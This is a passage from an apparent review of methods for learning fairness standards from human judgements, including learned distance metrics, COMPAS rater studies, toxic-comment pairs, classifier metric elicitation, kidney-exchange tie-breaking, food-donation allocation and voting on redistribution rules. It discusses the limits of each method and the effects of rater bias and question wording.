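Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, do without numerical questions and allow the rater to make mistakes. They apply the Bradley-Terry model to distances:

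$$P(a \text{ is closer to } b \text{ than to } c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d^2(a,c)\, -\, d^2(a,b))}}$$

They also assume that d is a Mahalanobis distance. Its square is a weighted sum of the squared differences between two people's features, such as income and repayment history, plus weighted terms for pairs of features. Learning d means learning these weights.

Because the rater gives no numerical answers, the scale of d comes entirely from the rater's errors. A careless rater, who often gets clear cases wrong, will seem to have smaller distances than a careful rater with the same views. If the developer used those smaller distances directly to cap differences in treatment, the rule would be stricter just because the rater was careless. The developer still has to find out how large a difference in treatment a given distance justifies.

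*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) treats which people are alike and how far apart their scores may be as separate questions. Similarity judgements determine which pairs of people the rule protects, and tolerance judgements set the largest gap allowed between their scores. One rater might think two defendants are alike and accept a gap of 0.1 between their risk scores, while another agrees they are alike but accepts no gap.

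### Should these two be treated alike?

A developer can also skip the distance and use the raters' answers directly to train a classifier, a program that sorts people into those who get a favourable decision and those who don't. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, describe a question about two people, A and B, with four possible answers: treat them the same, treat A at least as well as B, treat B at least as well as A, or no constraint. They give an example from tennis. After an umpire penalised Serena Williams for a verbal exchange in the 2018 US Open final, the player James Blake tweeted that he had said worse without being penalised. He was asking for Williams to be treated at least as well as he was. Such an answer leaves open whether either player deserved a penalty, and the classifier learns that from data on outcomes.

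Training then minimizes the classifier's errors subject to the raters' constraints. Two settings loosen those constraints. The first, γ, is a difference in probability small enough to ignore. If Blake escapes a penalty 80% of the time, Williams 50% of the time, and γ is 0.1, the difference exceeds γ by 0.2. The second, η, limits the average excess across all the pairs that raters saw, with more weight on constraints that more raters asked for. Raters who contradict themselves or each other reduce accuracy, but they can't make the constraints impossible to satisfy, because a classifier that treats everybody identically satisfies any set of them.

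Jung and colleagues measured that loss with 43 undergraduates and data on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and said whether the two in each pair should get the same prediction. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal history and type of charge, but not whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend.

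Some students' answers were much harder to satisfy than others. Without constraints, the classifier was wrong about 32% of defendants. For some students, a slight rise in errors removed most of the unfairness they had identified. For others, the classifier could become fairer only by mixing in random guesses, and it was wrong half the time when it fully met their constraints. More constraints generally led to more errors, but even among students who asked for about 16, error rates differed by nearly 8 percentage points at γ = 0.3.

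Jung and colleagues also pooled all 1,432 constraints. The classifier could be as accurate as an unconstrained one if it violated the average constraint by about 25%, and they conclude that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. A developer who chose that setting would lose no accuracy but would overrule the students where they disagreed with the most accurate classifier, which are the cases where asking them could have made a difference. The figures also come from the training records, and the students were not people whom COMPAS affects.

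The EXPLORE model of Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, uses a similar yes-or-no question to learn a distance. The rater says whether two people are comparable, meaning that they differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. The model assumes

$$p = P(\text{comparable}) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{d}}, \qquad d = (\varphi_1 - \varphi_2)^{\top}\, \Sigma\, (\varphi_1 - \varphi_2)$$

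where φ₁ and φ₂ are lists of numbers describing the two people and Σ is the table of weights to learn. Here d is a squared Mahalanobis distance. The factor of 2 makes the probability 100% when d is 0. It falls to 54% at d = 1 and 9% at d = 3. Training chooses the weights that maximise the log-likelihood of the answers, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss used for reward models, with p as the predicted probability. The log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so training cannot get stuck on a second-best set of them. Olson and colleagues lack that guarantee and need a separate first step to find a good starting point.

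Mukherjee and colleagues designed EXPLORE to learn from human answers, but they tested it on pairs they had labelled using fixed rules. In one experiment, they labelled any two popular baby names as comparable, and a positive word and a negative word as not comparable. The learned distance removed five of seven unwanted associations from a language system's representation of words, including links between African-American names and unpleasant words. In another experiment, they labelled two people as comparable if they had different genders and both earned more than $50,000 or both earned less. A rater who believed that employers underpay women could object to this rule, because a woman might earn less than $50,000 while an equally qualified man earned more.

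### Similarity inferred from ratings

Raters often find it quicker to rate people one at a time, and organisations may already hold such ratings. Lahoti and colleagues turn them into a fairness graph, a network in which a link between two people means that they deserve similar outcomes. Raters can supply links directly, or the software can link everyone who received the same rating. The method then computes a new description z of each person by minimising

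$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i,j} \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2\, W^{X}_{ij} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i,j} \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2\, W^{F}_{ij}$$

W<sup>X</sup> is large for people with similar records, W<sup>F</sup> is 1 for people linked in the fairness graph, and λ sets the balance between the two. A further condition stops the method from giving everybody the same description. A classifier trained on the new descriptions will tend to treat linked people alike, including new people no rater has seen.

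Lahoti and colleagues tried this on a task of predicting which US communities are violent, linking communities based on residents' star ratings of local crime and safety. Linked communities received the same prediction 68% of the time when all the ratings were used, and 59% of the time when only a tenth were. The classifier became less accurate because the residents' ratings and the crime records often disagreed. Either source could be wrong, and Lahoti and colleagues warn that residents tend to think well of their own neighbourhood's safety.

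Lahoti and colleagues doubt that raters can compare people from very different groups without repeating historical prejudice. They instead rank each group separately and link people at the same rank, so the top tenth of programming-language researchers are linked to the top tenth in machine learning. For COMPAS, they ranked African-American defendants and all other defendants separately, using the tool's own risk scores. No human judged these defendants, and the links between the two groups rest on the assumption that people of equal rank are equally deserving, whatever their true risk. Having raters rank each group would not have changed that assumption, which determines how the system treats the two groups relative to each other.

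For *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) recruited 29 US adults who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. All 20 judged the same 200 defendants, rating each one's risk of committing another crime within two years on a five-point scale and saying whether to grant bail. Their decisions matched what later happened 62.4% of the time, about as often as in earlier studies.

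Wang and colleagues trained three metric-learning methods on 140 defendants and tested them on the other 60, repeating this with ten random splits. In one test, they predicted each defendant's rating from those of the nearest neighbours under the learned distance. All three methods did about equally well, and only slightly better than an ordinary unweighted distance. The second test used triplets of defendants and measured how often the learned distance put one defendant closer to whichever of the other two had the more similar rating. The learned distances were clearly better than the unweighted one on this test. When Wang and colleagues ran one of the methods on the COMPAS tool's own scores, the gain was smaller unless they limited the test to widely separated scores. Without that limit, the unweighted distance got 40% of triplets wrong and the learned one 37% to 39%.

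These results show that a distance can partly capture how people rate risk. It is less clear whether it captures fairness, because nobody asked the raters which defendants deserved the same treatment. Wang and colleagues paid a bonus for each bail decision that matched the defendant's later record, which rewards good prediction. A rater who thought two defendants were equally risky had no way to report a belief that police had watched one of them more closely.

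### Rewritten comments

With text, the developer can create the pairs. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers that flag toxic online comments. Such a classifier should usually give the same answer if a comment mentions Muslims instead of Christians. Earlier researchers produced pairs like this by swapping words from a list, but a swap can change the meaning. For example, changing "so old" to "so gay" in a comment about a movie turns a complaint into a slur.

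Dorner and colleagues used word lists, GPT-3 and a model trained to change which group a comment mentions to build a pool of 100,000 pairs of comments. They asked crowdworkers whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment in a pair and keep the other. As in Jung and colleagues' scheme, workers could also answer that deleting one of them was easier to justify, or that it was fine to delete either one and keep the other.

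Nine workers judged each of 720 pairs. Workers called different treatment unfair in 83% to 86% of individual answers, depending on how the pair was made, and the majority called it unfair for 94% to 98% of pairs. Results differed slightly between comments about gender, race and religion. To qualify, workers had to give the expected answer on at least nine of ten obvious pairs. This test kept out bots and people who had misunderstood the task, but it may also have raised agreement.

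To cover the rest of the pool, Dorner and colleagues trained a model on 5,490 labelled pairs to predict the workers' answers. On 500 new pairs, it correctly classified 87% of those that the majority wanted treated alike but only 47% of those that the majority did not. A single worker's answer was often unreliable for pairs in the second group. Dorner and colleagues collected two more opinions on each of 500 training pairs that one worker had marked for equal treatment and for which the model's prediction was uncertain. The majority overturned the original answer for 47% of these pairs.

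Finally, Dorner and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers with a penalty for treating paired comments differently. Applying the penalty to the whole pool of pairs raised the share of human-approved pairs that got the same answer from 82% to 96.5%. Removing the pairs that the model predicted people would reject raised it to 97.4%, too small a change to be a clear improvement. Most of the gain came from the automatically written pairs, and the human labels mainly confirmed that those pairs were reasonable. The labels were more useful when the pool was bad. After the researchers added 10,000 pairs that matched a toxic comment with a harmless one, filtering raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments, from 71% to 79%.

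### Is there a fair-minded arbiter?

Ilvento assumes that the arbiter has no explicit biases, understands the task and answers honestly. The main results also assume that all arbiters agree, don't change their minds during the questioning, and give numerical answers that match their relative comparisons.

Real raters come closest to this on easy cases, such as most of the rewritten comments. They disagree more on harder tasks. Wang and colleagues' raters would on average have granted bail to 19% of the defendants they thought extremely likely to reoffend, but one rater would have granted it to none of them and another to 77%. So two raters can agree on who is similar and still disagree on how to treat them. It is also doubtful that raters know enough when their decisions match the outcome only 62% of the time. Ilvento points out that an arbiter can judge only what the screen shows, and that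 a year away from school means something different if the student was ill than if the school had suspended them.

Ilvento relaxes the model by letting the arbiter say that a comparison is "too close to call" and give numerical answers with limited errors. The method still works, but the learned distances have larger errors. This allows for imprecise judgements but not for raters who confidently give opposite answers, for whom Ilvento recommends discussion. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that people mostly agree about fairness and aim to capture what they agree on. Lahoti and colleagues accept incomplete and noisy links but acknowledge that their method loses its advantage when judges lack consensus.

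Satisfying everyone's standard of fairness can require larger changes to scores than satisfying any one person's. In an example from Shah, four people have scores of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. One standard treats the first two as alike and the last two as alike, and lets the scores of similar people differ by at most ⅙. Another applies the same limit to the middle two only. Either standard can be met alone by moving each score by at most 1⁄12. Meeting both requires moves of up to ¼, because the three limits of ⅙ together keep the first and last scores within ½ of each other, even though neither standard compares those two people.

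Disagreement among raters warns the developer of a problem, but a bias the raters share produces agreement, which the methods treat as evidence. Suppose raters judge many pairs of loan applicants who differ only in gender. If they call 90% of the pairs comparable, EXPLORE fits a distance of 0.2 between a man and a woman with the same finances. If they call only 60% comparable, the distance is 0.85. The model cannot distinguish prejudice from careless clicking, and hiring more raters with the same prejudice makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

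The damage biased raters can do also depends on which answers the question allows. If they can only ask for equal treatment, they can leave people unprotected but cannot require the classifier to disadvantage them. The option "treat A at least as well as B" lets raters express more, but it also lets those who share a prejudice write that prejudice into the constraints.

Ilvento suggests a check for biases that raters don't know they have. The system asks a rater whether a sensitive feature such as race should affect a judgement. If the rater says no, other raters judge the same case with that feature hidden or changed, and a different answer is a reason to examine the judgement further. This won't catch raters who openly think that race should count, or a bias that works through other details, such as arrests in a heavily policed area. In their income experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues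 addressed bias more directly by removing from the learned distance the direction that best predicted gender, but this works only for a bias the developer has thought of.

Jung and colleagues' algorithm can add a group-fairness rule, such as equal error rates, to the raters' constraints. Shah shows why some comparison across groups is necessary. If each community's raters compare only their own members, a system could score everyone in one community 0 and everyone in another 1 without breaking any constraint.

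## Asking which outcome is fairer

A rater who compares two defendants or two loan applicants does not see how the system treats everyone else. Raters can judge that treatment only if the developer asks them about outcomes: which of two classifiers makes more acceptable mistakes, who should get a scarce kidney or a load of donated food, or which rule for sharing money is better.

### Comparing classifiers by their errors

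In the scheme of Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, a rater sees the error rates of two classifiers, group by group, and picks the better classifier. For a lender, the errors are refusing people who would have repaid and approving people who will default. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that the rater prefers whichever classifier has the lower cost Ψ:

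$$\Psi = (1-\lambda)\,\langle a,\, r\rangle \;+\; \lambda \sum_{u<v} \big\langle b^{uv},\, |r^u - r^v| \big\rangle$$

Here r lists the overall rate of each kind of mistake, and r<sup>u</sup> lists the rates in group u. The angle brackets denote a weighted sum of the rates or gaps. The weights in a are the misclassification costs, which measure how bad each kind of mistake is. The weights in b<sup>uv</sup> measure how bad each gap between groups u and v is, and λ, from 0 to 1, sets the trade-off between accuracy and equality. Many standard definitions of group fairness, including a weighted form of equalized odds, are special cases of the penalty on gaps.

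Suppose a rater cares only about wrongful refusals, and two groups have equal numbers of good borrowers. One classifier refuses 10% of the good borrowers in the first group and 30% in the second, so the overall rate is 20% and the gap is 20 points. A second classifier refuses 22% in both groups. The costs are 20 for the first classifier, whatever λ is, and 22 × (1 − λ) for the second. A rater who picks the second classifier must therefore have a λ above about 0.09.

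With all the weights unknown, a single answer could have many explanations. The algorithm gets round this by choosing comparisons in which most of the formula drops out:

1. To find the misclassification costs, it compares classifiers that have the same error rates in every group. There are no gaps, so the answers depend only on a. A binary search narrows the range of possible weights with each round of answers.
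2. To find the fairness penalty, it gives one group a trivial classifier, which makes the same decision about everybody, and varies the error rates of the other group. The trivial classifier's error rates are all 0% or 100%, so it is clear in advance which group has the higher rate of each mistake, and the absolute values disappear from the formula. Two such searches, with different trivial classifiers, give enough equations to separate b from a. With more than two groups, the algorithm repeats this for different ways of splitting the groups into two sets.
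3. To find λ, it gives every group but one a classifier that guesses at random, and gives the remaining group error rates at least as high. The weights are now known, so one more binary search over λ is enough.

The number of comparisons grows roughly as m²q log(1/ε), where m is the number of groups, q is the number of kinds of mistake and ε is the precision of the search. The settings in Hiranandani and colleagues' experiments imply about 550 comparisons for a yes-or-no decision and two groups, which would take a rater more than nine hours at one minute each. Four groups would need about 2,250 comparisons and eight groups about 9,700.

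Hiranandani and colleagues tested the algorithm on scripted raters, which they call oracles, instead of people. Each oracle had its own randomly chosen weights. They tried 100 sets of weights for every combination of two to five classes and two to five groups, and the algorithm recovered weights close to the true ones. They also used the recovered metrics to rank 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets. These rankings matched the oracles' rankings almost perfectly, and more closely than rankings based on common defaults such as plain accuracy.

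The experiments show that the search works for a rater who follows the formula, but real raters may not follow it. The formula counts only the size of a gap, not which group suffers the extra mistakes, so a rater cannot use it to express the view that wronging a group lenders have long excluded is worse. The second step also calls for odd comparisons. A rater might have to choose between two lenders that both refuse every applicant from one group and differ only in how they treat the other, and could reasonably find both intolerable.

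Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond*, allow for raters who mind large gaps disproportionately. If the penalty depends on the square of the gap, a gap of 20 points is four times as bad as one of 10, rather than twice as bad. Without groups, their metric is

$$\phi(r) = \langle a,\, r\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} B\, r$$

where r now lists the rates of correct predictions, higher values are better, and the matrix B describes the curvature. Over a short stretch, a curve is nearly straight, so the earlier search for linear weights still works if the classifiers in each comparison are very similar. The algorithm finds the slope around the random classifier, moves a little way in one direction and finds the slope again. The change in slope gives one column of B. Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons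 grows only in proportion to the number of unknown weights, and that no method could do much better.

They too tested the method on scripted raters, and it may suit people less well than the linear method. People are most likely to make mistakes when comparing nearly identical classifiers. The guarantees in the 2020 paper still hold if raters answer wrongly when two classifiers have almost the same cost, but only if they answer all other comparisons correctly.

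### Ten people and a cancer test

Ten volunteers, all graduates aged 25 to 28, were the first people to use metric elicitation. In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022), they compared classifiers that diagnose breast cancer. For each classifier, a flow chart and a bar chart showed how many patients out of 100 it would diagnose correctly, how many cancers it would miss and how many healthy people it would wrongly diagnose with cancer. The software used each answer to choose the next comparisons, and stopped once it had narrowed the relative weight each volunteer gave the two mistakes to a range of 0.05, which takes up to 20 comparisons.

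The resulting weights differed widely. For one volunteer, a missed cancer was as bad as about 31 false alarms, and for another it was as bad as fewer than two. All ten knew which mistake was worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They agreed that comparing classifiers was easier than naming a number, which is some support for asking people to compare.

The volunteers then answered 15 more comparisons, chosen at random. The learned weights predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's answers, and at least 87% for nine of the ten. Ali and colleagues point out that they had no baseline for these figures. Random pairs are often easy, and a crude rule such as "choose the classifier that misses fewer cancers" might have predicted nearly as well. The study also treated all patients as one group, so it tested only the first of the three steps above. It left open whether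 people can give usable answers about gaps between groups or about the trade-off with accuracy.

### Choosing the groups and the limits

Before either elicitation algorithm can start, somebody must decide which groups to compare and what form the penalty takes. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) gave these decisions to 26 potential credit applicants with no expertise in AI. The scenario was a system that rates people's credit as good or bad, based on a well-known German dataset with 1,000 people and 20 features. In individual sessions, participants thought aloud as they used an interactive tool to choose the features on which the system should be fair, rank them, match each with a definition of fairness and set the largest acceptable violation.

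According to Luo and colleagues, experts usually check one or a few legally protected features, often using the same definition of fairness for all of them. They commonly accept a gap of up to 10% between groups, or require one group's rate of favourable decisions to be at least 80% of the other's. The participants wanted fairness on many features that the law does not protect, and they chose different definitions for different features. Their limits varied from person to person but were stricter than the usual ones. Some preferred to design their own definition.

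With 26 participants, the study can show the range of people's views but not how common each one is. It does suggest that metric elicitation leaves out much of what people would want to decide. If a developer protects three features with two values each, they combine into eight groups, which require about 9,700 comparisons. Checking each feature separately would take far fewer comparisons but would miss a system that is unfair only to, say, older women.

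A limit also gives less information than a comparison. Someone who will accept a gap of no more than 2 points has not said how many extra mistakes they would accept to reach it, which is what λ measures. Strict limits on many features may conflict, since reducing the gap on one feature can widen it on another. A developer could therefore let people choose the features and definitions first, then use comparisons to find out how much accuracy they would give up to reduce the gaps.

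### Which patient gets the kidney

Error rates are abstract, and many raters will find it easier to judge who should get something. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors have the wrong blood or tissue type swap donors. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and often several sets tie. For instance, two patients with blood type B, whose donors have type A, may both need to swap with the only patient who has type A and a type B donor. Only one of them can, and either swap gives two transplants.

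Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's judgements to break such ties. They first asked 100 online workers to name four patient attributes that a policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the question had mentioned age as an example. The corresponding counts were 53 and 5 for health related to behaviour, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health. Having dependents came fourth, far behind these three.

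Freedman and colleagues used the top three attributes to create eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 workers each saw all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the 8,092 answers. The model gives each patient a positive score, and the chance of choosing A over B is A's score divided by the sum of the two scores.

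| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
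| 70, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores measure how predictably people choose one patient over another. The top patient's score is about four times the second's, but Freedman and colleagues warn against concluding that saving the first is four times as important. If every rater slightly preferred the first patient, the first would win every time, and the gap in scores would be enormous although nobody felt strongly. The raters had also never chosen between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another. For both reasons, Freedman and colleagues would not let the scores reduce the number of transplants. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the solution with the highest total score among those that reach it.

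The scores made a large difference even though they were used only to break ties. Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. Without them, the rate was about the same for all eight kinds of patient, but with them, the algorithm matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, gave almost the same matches, so for this use the labels only need to give the right order.

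Nearly all of the effect fell on hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other patients usually find a match whatever their priority. So a heavy drinker with type O blood could lose a good deal from these priorities, while one with type AB would lose almost nothing. The raters had no chance to judge whether this was fair, because they were shown two patients and one kidney and never saw the pattern of matches their answers would produce.

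It is also unclear how far the answers reflect views about fairness. The workers said who should receive the kidney, and a worker might choose the 30-year-old because a transplant would give that patient more years of life, or because the 70-year-old has already had those years. The first reason is about total benefit and the second about equality. Similarly, a worker might rank a heavy drinker lower because they expect the drinker to do worse after surgery, or because they think the drinker deserves the kidney less. The workers preferred a light drinker with cancer in remission to a heavy drinker without cancer, and they were more willing to name behaviour than general health as a reason for priority. Both findings fit a judgement about what patients deserve, but they don't rule out a guess about prognosis.

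A developer could separate these reasons by telling raters how long each patient would live with and without the transplant. If raters still ranked heavy drinkers lower when those figures were equal, prognosis could not be the explanation. Freedman and colleagues suggest that whoever sets real priorities should get expert advice about prognosis, and they do not recommend using their own weights. They would involve patients, donors and surgeons, and would ask about more than two ages. Each worker judged each pair only once, so the study does not show whether the same person would choose the same patient another day.

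### Sharing out donated food

WeBuildAI, a project published in 2019, put such questions to the people whom an allocation affects. 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, collects food that shops and caterers can't sell in time and sends it to shelters, food pantries and similar organisations. Each dispatcher placed more than 100 donations by hand on a busy day, and a fifth of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more evenly without sending volunteers on much longer drives. A research team spent a year building one with the nonprofit.

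The team recruited 23 participants from the nonprofit's staff, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and food donors. In a one-hour session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, size, food access, income and poverty in the neighbourhood, and how recently and how often they had received food. The team fitted a separate model to each person's answers, a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model with normally distributed errors. A recipient's score was a weighted sum of its features.

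Participants could then write their own scoring rule, assigning points for poverty, a short drive and other factors. Fifteen people saw their two models side by side, without labels, along with cases on which the models disagreed. Ten chose the model that the software had learned from comparisons, and five chose the rule they had written. For the 14 people who answered 50 new comparisons, the learned models predicted 83% of the answers on average and the written rules 78%. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% for one volunteer to 94% for a member of staff at a food pantry.

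Some participants chose between models on grounds other than predictive accuracy. A shelter director kept the written rule, which predicted 76% of the director's answers, over the learned model, which predicted 90%, because the director thought policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case decisions. One staff member's comparisons gave most weight to travel time and the date of the last donation, because the questions brought daily operations to mind, but the same person's written rule favoured poor neighbourhoods. This staff member chose the learned model as more practical. The comparisons had evidently measured what a dispatcher would do, including what is convenient, while the written rule was closer to an ideal of fairness.

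In the final system, all 23 models vote on every donation by ranking the possible recipients. Under the Borda rule, a recipient gets no points for last place in a ranking, one point for the place above, and so on. All but one of the participants who discussed the matter thought that some groups should have more say than others. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. A dispatcher sees the 12 recipients with the most points and makes the final choice.

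The team ran the algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations. Human dispatchers had given the less-favoured half of the recipients about 5% of the donations, and the algorithm gave them about 20%. The median poverty rate in the neighbourhoods that received food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, while the median trip fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. Because the test used past records, it could not show whether volunteers and recipients would have accepted the new assignments. The people who eat the food also had no vote, and staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them, partly because the nonprofit had no contact details for them.

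### Voting on a redistribution rule

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people play an investment game under two rules for sharing money and then vote for one, whereas participants in the food project said what they thought the system should do. The game has four players and ten rounds. In each round, one player, the head, receives 10 coins, and the other three, the tails, each receive the same amount, which is at most 10. Everyone decides privately how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

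Koster and colleagues compared their system with three established rules. Suppose the three tails each contribute both of their 2 coins, while the head contributes 4 of 10. The fund grows from 10 coins to 16.

- The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone 4 coins. A player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so it pays to contribute nothing and live off the others.
- The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins for each coin contributed, so the head gets 6.4 and each tail 3.2. Contributing always pays, but the initial inequality remains.
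- The liberal egalitarian rule pays people according to the share of their own coins that they contributed. The head gave 40% and the tails 100%, so the head gets 1.9 coins and each tail 4.7. The head has lost by contributing and may stop.

To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues trained a neural network by reinforcement learning. Training needed far more games than people could play, so they first built virtual players, networks that learned from thousands of earlier participants to predict how much a person would contribute next. The virtual players' votes came from a formula:

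$$P(\text{vote for } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(R_A - R_B)}}$$

R<sub>A</sub> is the player's total payout from the fund under rule A, divided by the coins the player receives each round, and R<sub>B</sub> is the same for rule B. A tail who receives 2 coins each round votes for rule A 67% of the time if it pays them one coin more than rule B over the whole game. A head who receives 10 coins each round votes for it only 53% of the time for the same gain. The formula has no term for fairness or for what anyone else receives.

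Koster and colleagues trained the network to find a rule that would win as many of these votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was the strongest established rule in simulated elections. They then tested the resulting rule on new people, added the new data and repeated the process. The final rule is broadly liberal egalitarian, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. In the example above, the head would get very little for contributing 40%.

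In the main experiments, people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a competing rule, in random order, and then voted. A rule's share of the four votes became its chance of applying in a final set of paid rounds, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The learned rule won about 66% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61% against the libertarian one and 54% against the liberal egalitarian one. The table shows the learned rule's vote share at each level of inequality, next to the virtual players' votes.

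| Rival rule and voters | Tails get 2 coins | 4 coins | 6 coins | 8 coins | 10 coins (equal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian, people | 57 | 70 | 63 | 69 | 71 |
| Strict egalitarian, virtual players | 61 | 62 | 64 | 64 | 68 |
| Libertarian, people | 62 | 67 | 58 | 58 | 60 |
| Libertarian, virtual players | 61 | 55 | 53 | 52 | 52 |
| Liberal egalitarian, people | 44 | 52 | 58 | 51 | 65 |
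| Liberal egalitarian, virtual players | 51 | 51 | 52 | 52 | 52 |

The virtual players usually predicted the winner, but they were poor at predicting the margin. They predicted that the learned rule would narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality. Among real people, the learned rule won clearly when everyone started equal but received a minority of votes when inequality was greatest. The difference between the rules was not statistically reliable when the two most unequal conditions were combined.

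Koster and colleagues also trained a rule on virtual "rational" players, which adjust their contributions to maximise their own return and need no human data. When coins were unequal, this rule paid mainly the tails, who hold three of the four votes. But real heads soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody, and 57% of people preferred the rule trained on imitations of humans. Both kinds of virtual player voted by the same formula, so the advantage came from modelling how people contribute, not from knowing more about what they find fair.

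People did no better as designers. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players as referees, who divided the fund by hand and earned £2 for each vote they won. New players gave 63% of their votes to the learned rule over the referees' divisions. The referees were too reluctant to give heads a low payout, and rewarded tails too little for contributing most of what they had. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews related work that uses machine learning to design auctions and tax policies.

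A vote in this game is a poor measure of what people think is fair, because the voters also receive the payouts. The best predictor of real votes across all the rivals was the voter's own payout relative to the coins they started with. Adding the inequality of the outcome or the payouts to other players made the statistical model fit less well. After voting, players also said which rule was fairer, which would make everyone better off and which would make them personally better off. Each answer helped predict the vote, but personal benefit was by far the strongest predictor. Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested".

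Majority voting can still produce a rule that looks fair if the disadvantaged people are the majority, as the tails are in this game. With three heads and one tail, the same method could favour the heads, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that it could sacrifice a minority in other settings. A developer who wanted a fairness judgement could train the virtual players on people's answers about which rule was fairer. But the human players gave those answers just after a vote that affected their own pay, so self-interest may have influenced them too.

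## How wording, information and personal stake change the answers

The voters in the investment game had their own money at stake in the rule they chose. They might have favoured a different rule if they had been dividing somebody else's money or answering a differently worded question. A developer who collects fairness labels has to decide how to word the question, what to show raters and whether raters gain anything from their answers. Each of these choices can change the standard of fairness that the labels record.

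### Two questions about the same treasure

Hosseini and colleagues tested the effect of wording on 150 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker played one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure. Workers saw which items were in their pirate's bundle and what every item was worth to that pirate, a random number from 1 to 50. Each worker judged ten divisions, which the researchers chose to meet particular standards, such as envy-freeness or the maximin share. Everyone earned $1 regardless of their answers.

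Some workers were asked, "Do you find your share acceptable?" Others could keep their bundle or swap it for another pirate's, and the researchers counted keeping it as judging it fair. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to language models in *Fair Like Us?* and report the overall human figures for workers who could see every bundle. Those asked the question called their share acceptable 73% of the time, but those offered a swap kept their share only 31% of the time.

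The table breaks these figures down by what the workers saw. Each percentage covers 300 answers from 30 workers and is calculated from the accuracy that Hosseini and colleagues report for a program that always guesses the group's most common answer.

| What workers saw | Called their share acceptable | Kept their share when offered a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Own bundle and own values | 69% | Not tested |
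| All bundles and own values | 81% | 34% |
| All bundles, own values and other pirates' values | 65% | 28% |

Much of the gap between answers to the two questions comes from the divisions workers were shown. Among workers who could swap but knew only their own values, another pirate held a more valuable bundle in 224 of the 300 cases, and the workers took a more valuable one in 190 of those. A worker who always chose the most valuable bundle would have kept the original in the other 76 cases, or 25% of the time, not far below the actual 34%. A person can also be content with a share and still prefer a bigger one. If Hosseini and colleagues had included more envy-free divisions, workers would probably have kept their shares more often, even with the same views about fairness.

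Answers to the two questions also support different theories of fairness. Workers who could swap kept their share significantly more often in envy-free divisions than in any other kind, and the best predictor of their choice was how much they could gain by swapping. Workers asked about acceptability did not rate envy-free divisions significantly higher than proportional ones, and what they received mattered more than how it compared with other bundles. Those who saw only their own bundle rated bundles just below the maximin share far less acceptable than any others.

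A reward model would reproduce this difference. Suppose one pirate values the whole treasure at 240, their own bundle at 70 and another pirate's bundle at 90. A model trained on answers about acceptability would probably approve the division, because 70 is more than a quarter of 240. A model trained on answers about swapping would probably reject it, because the pirate would rather have the other bundle.

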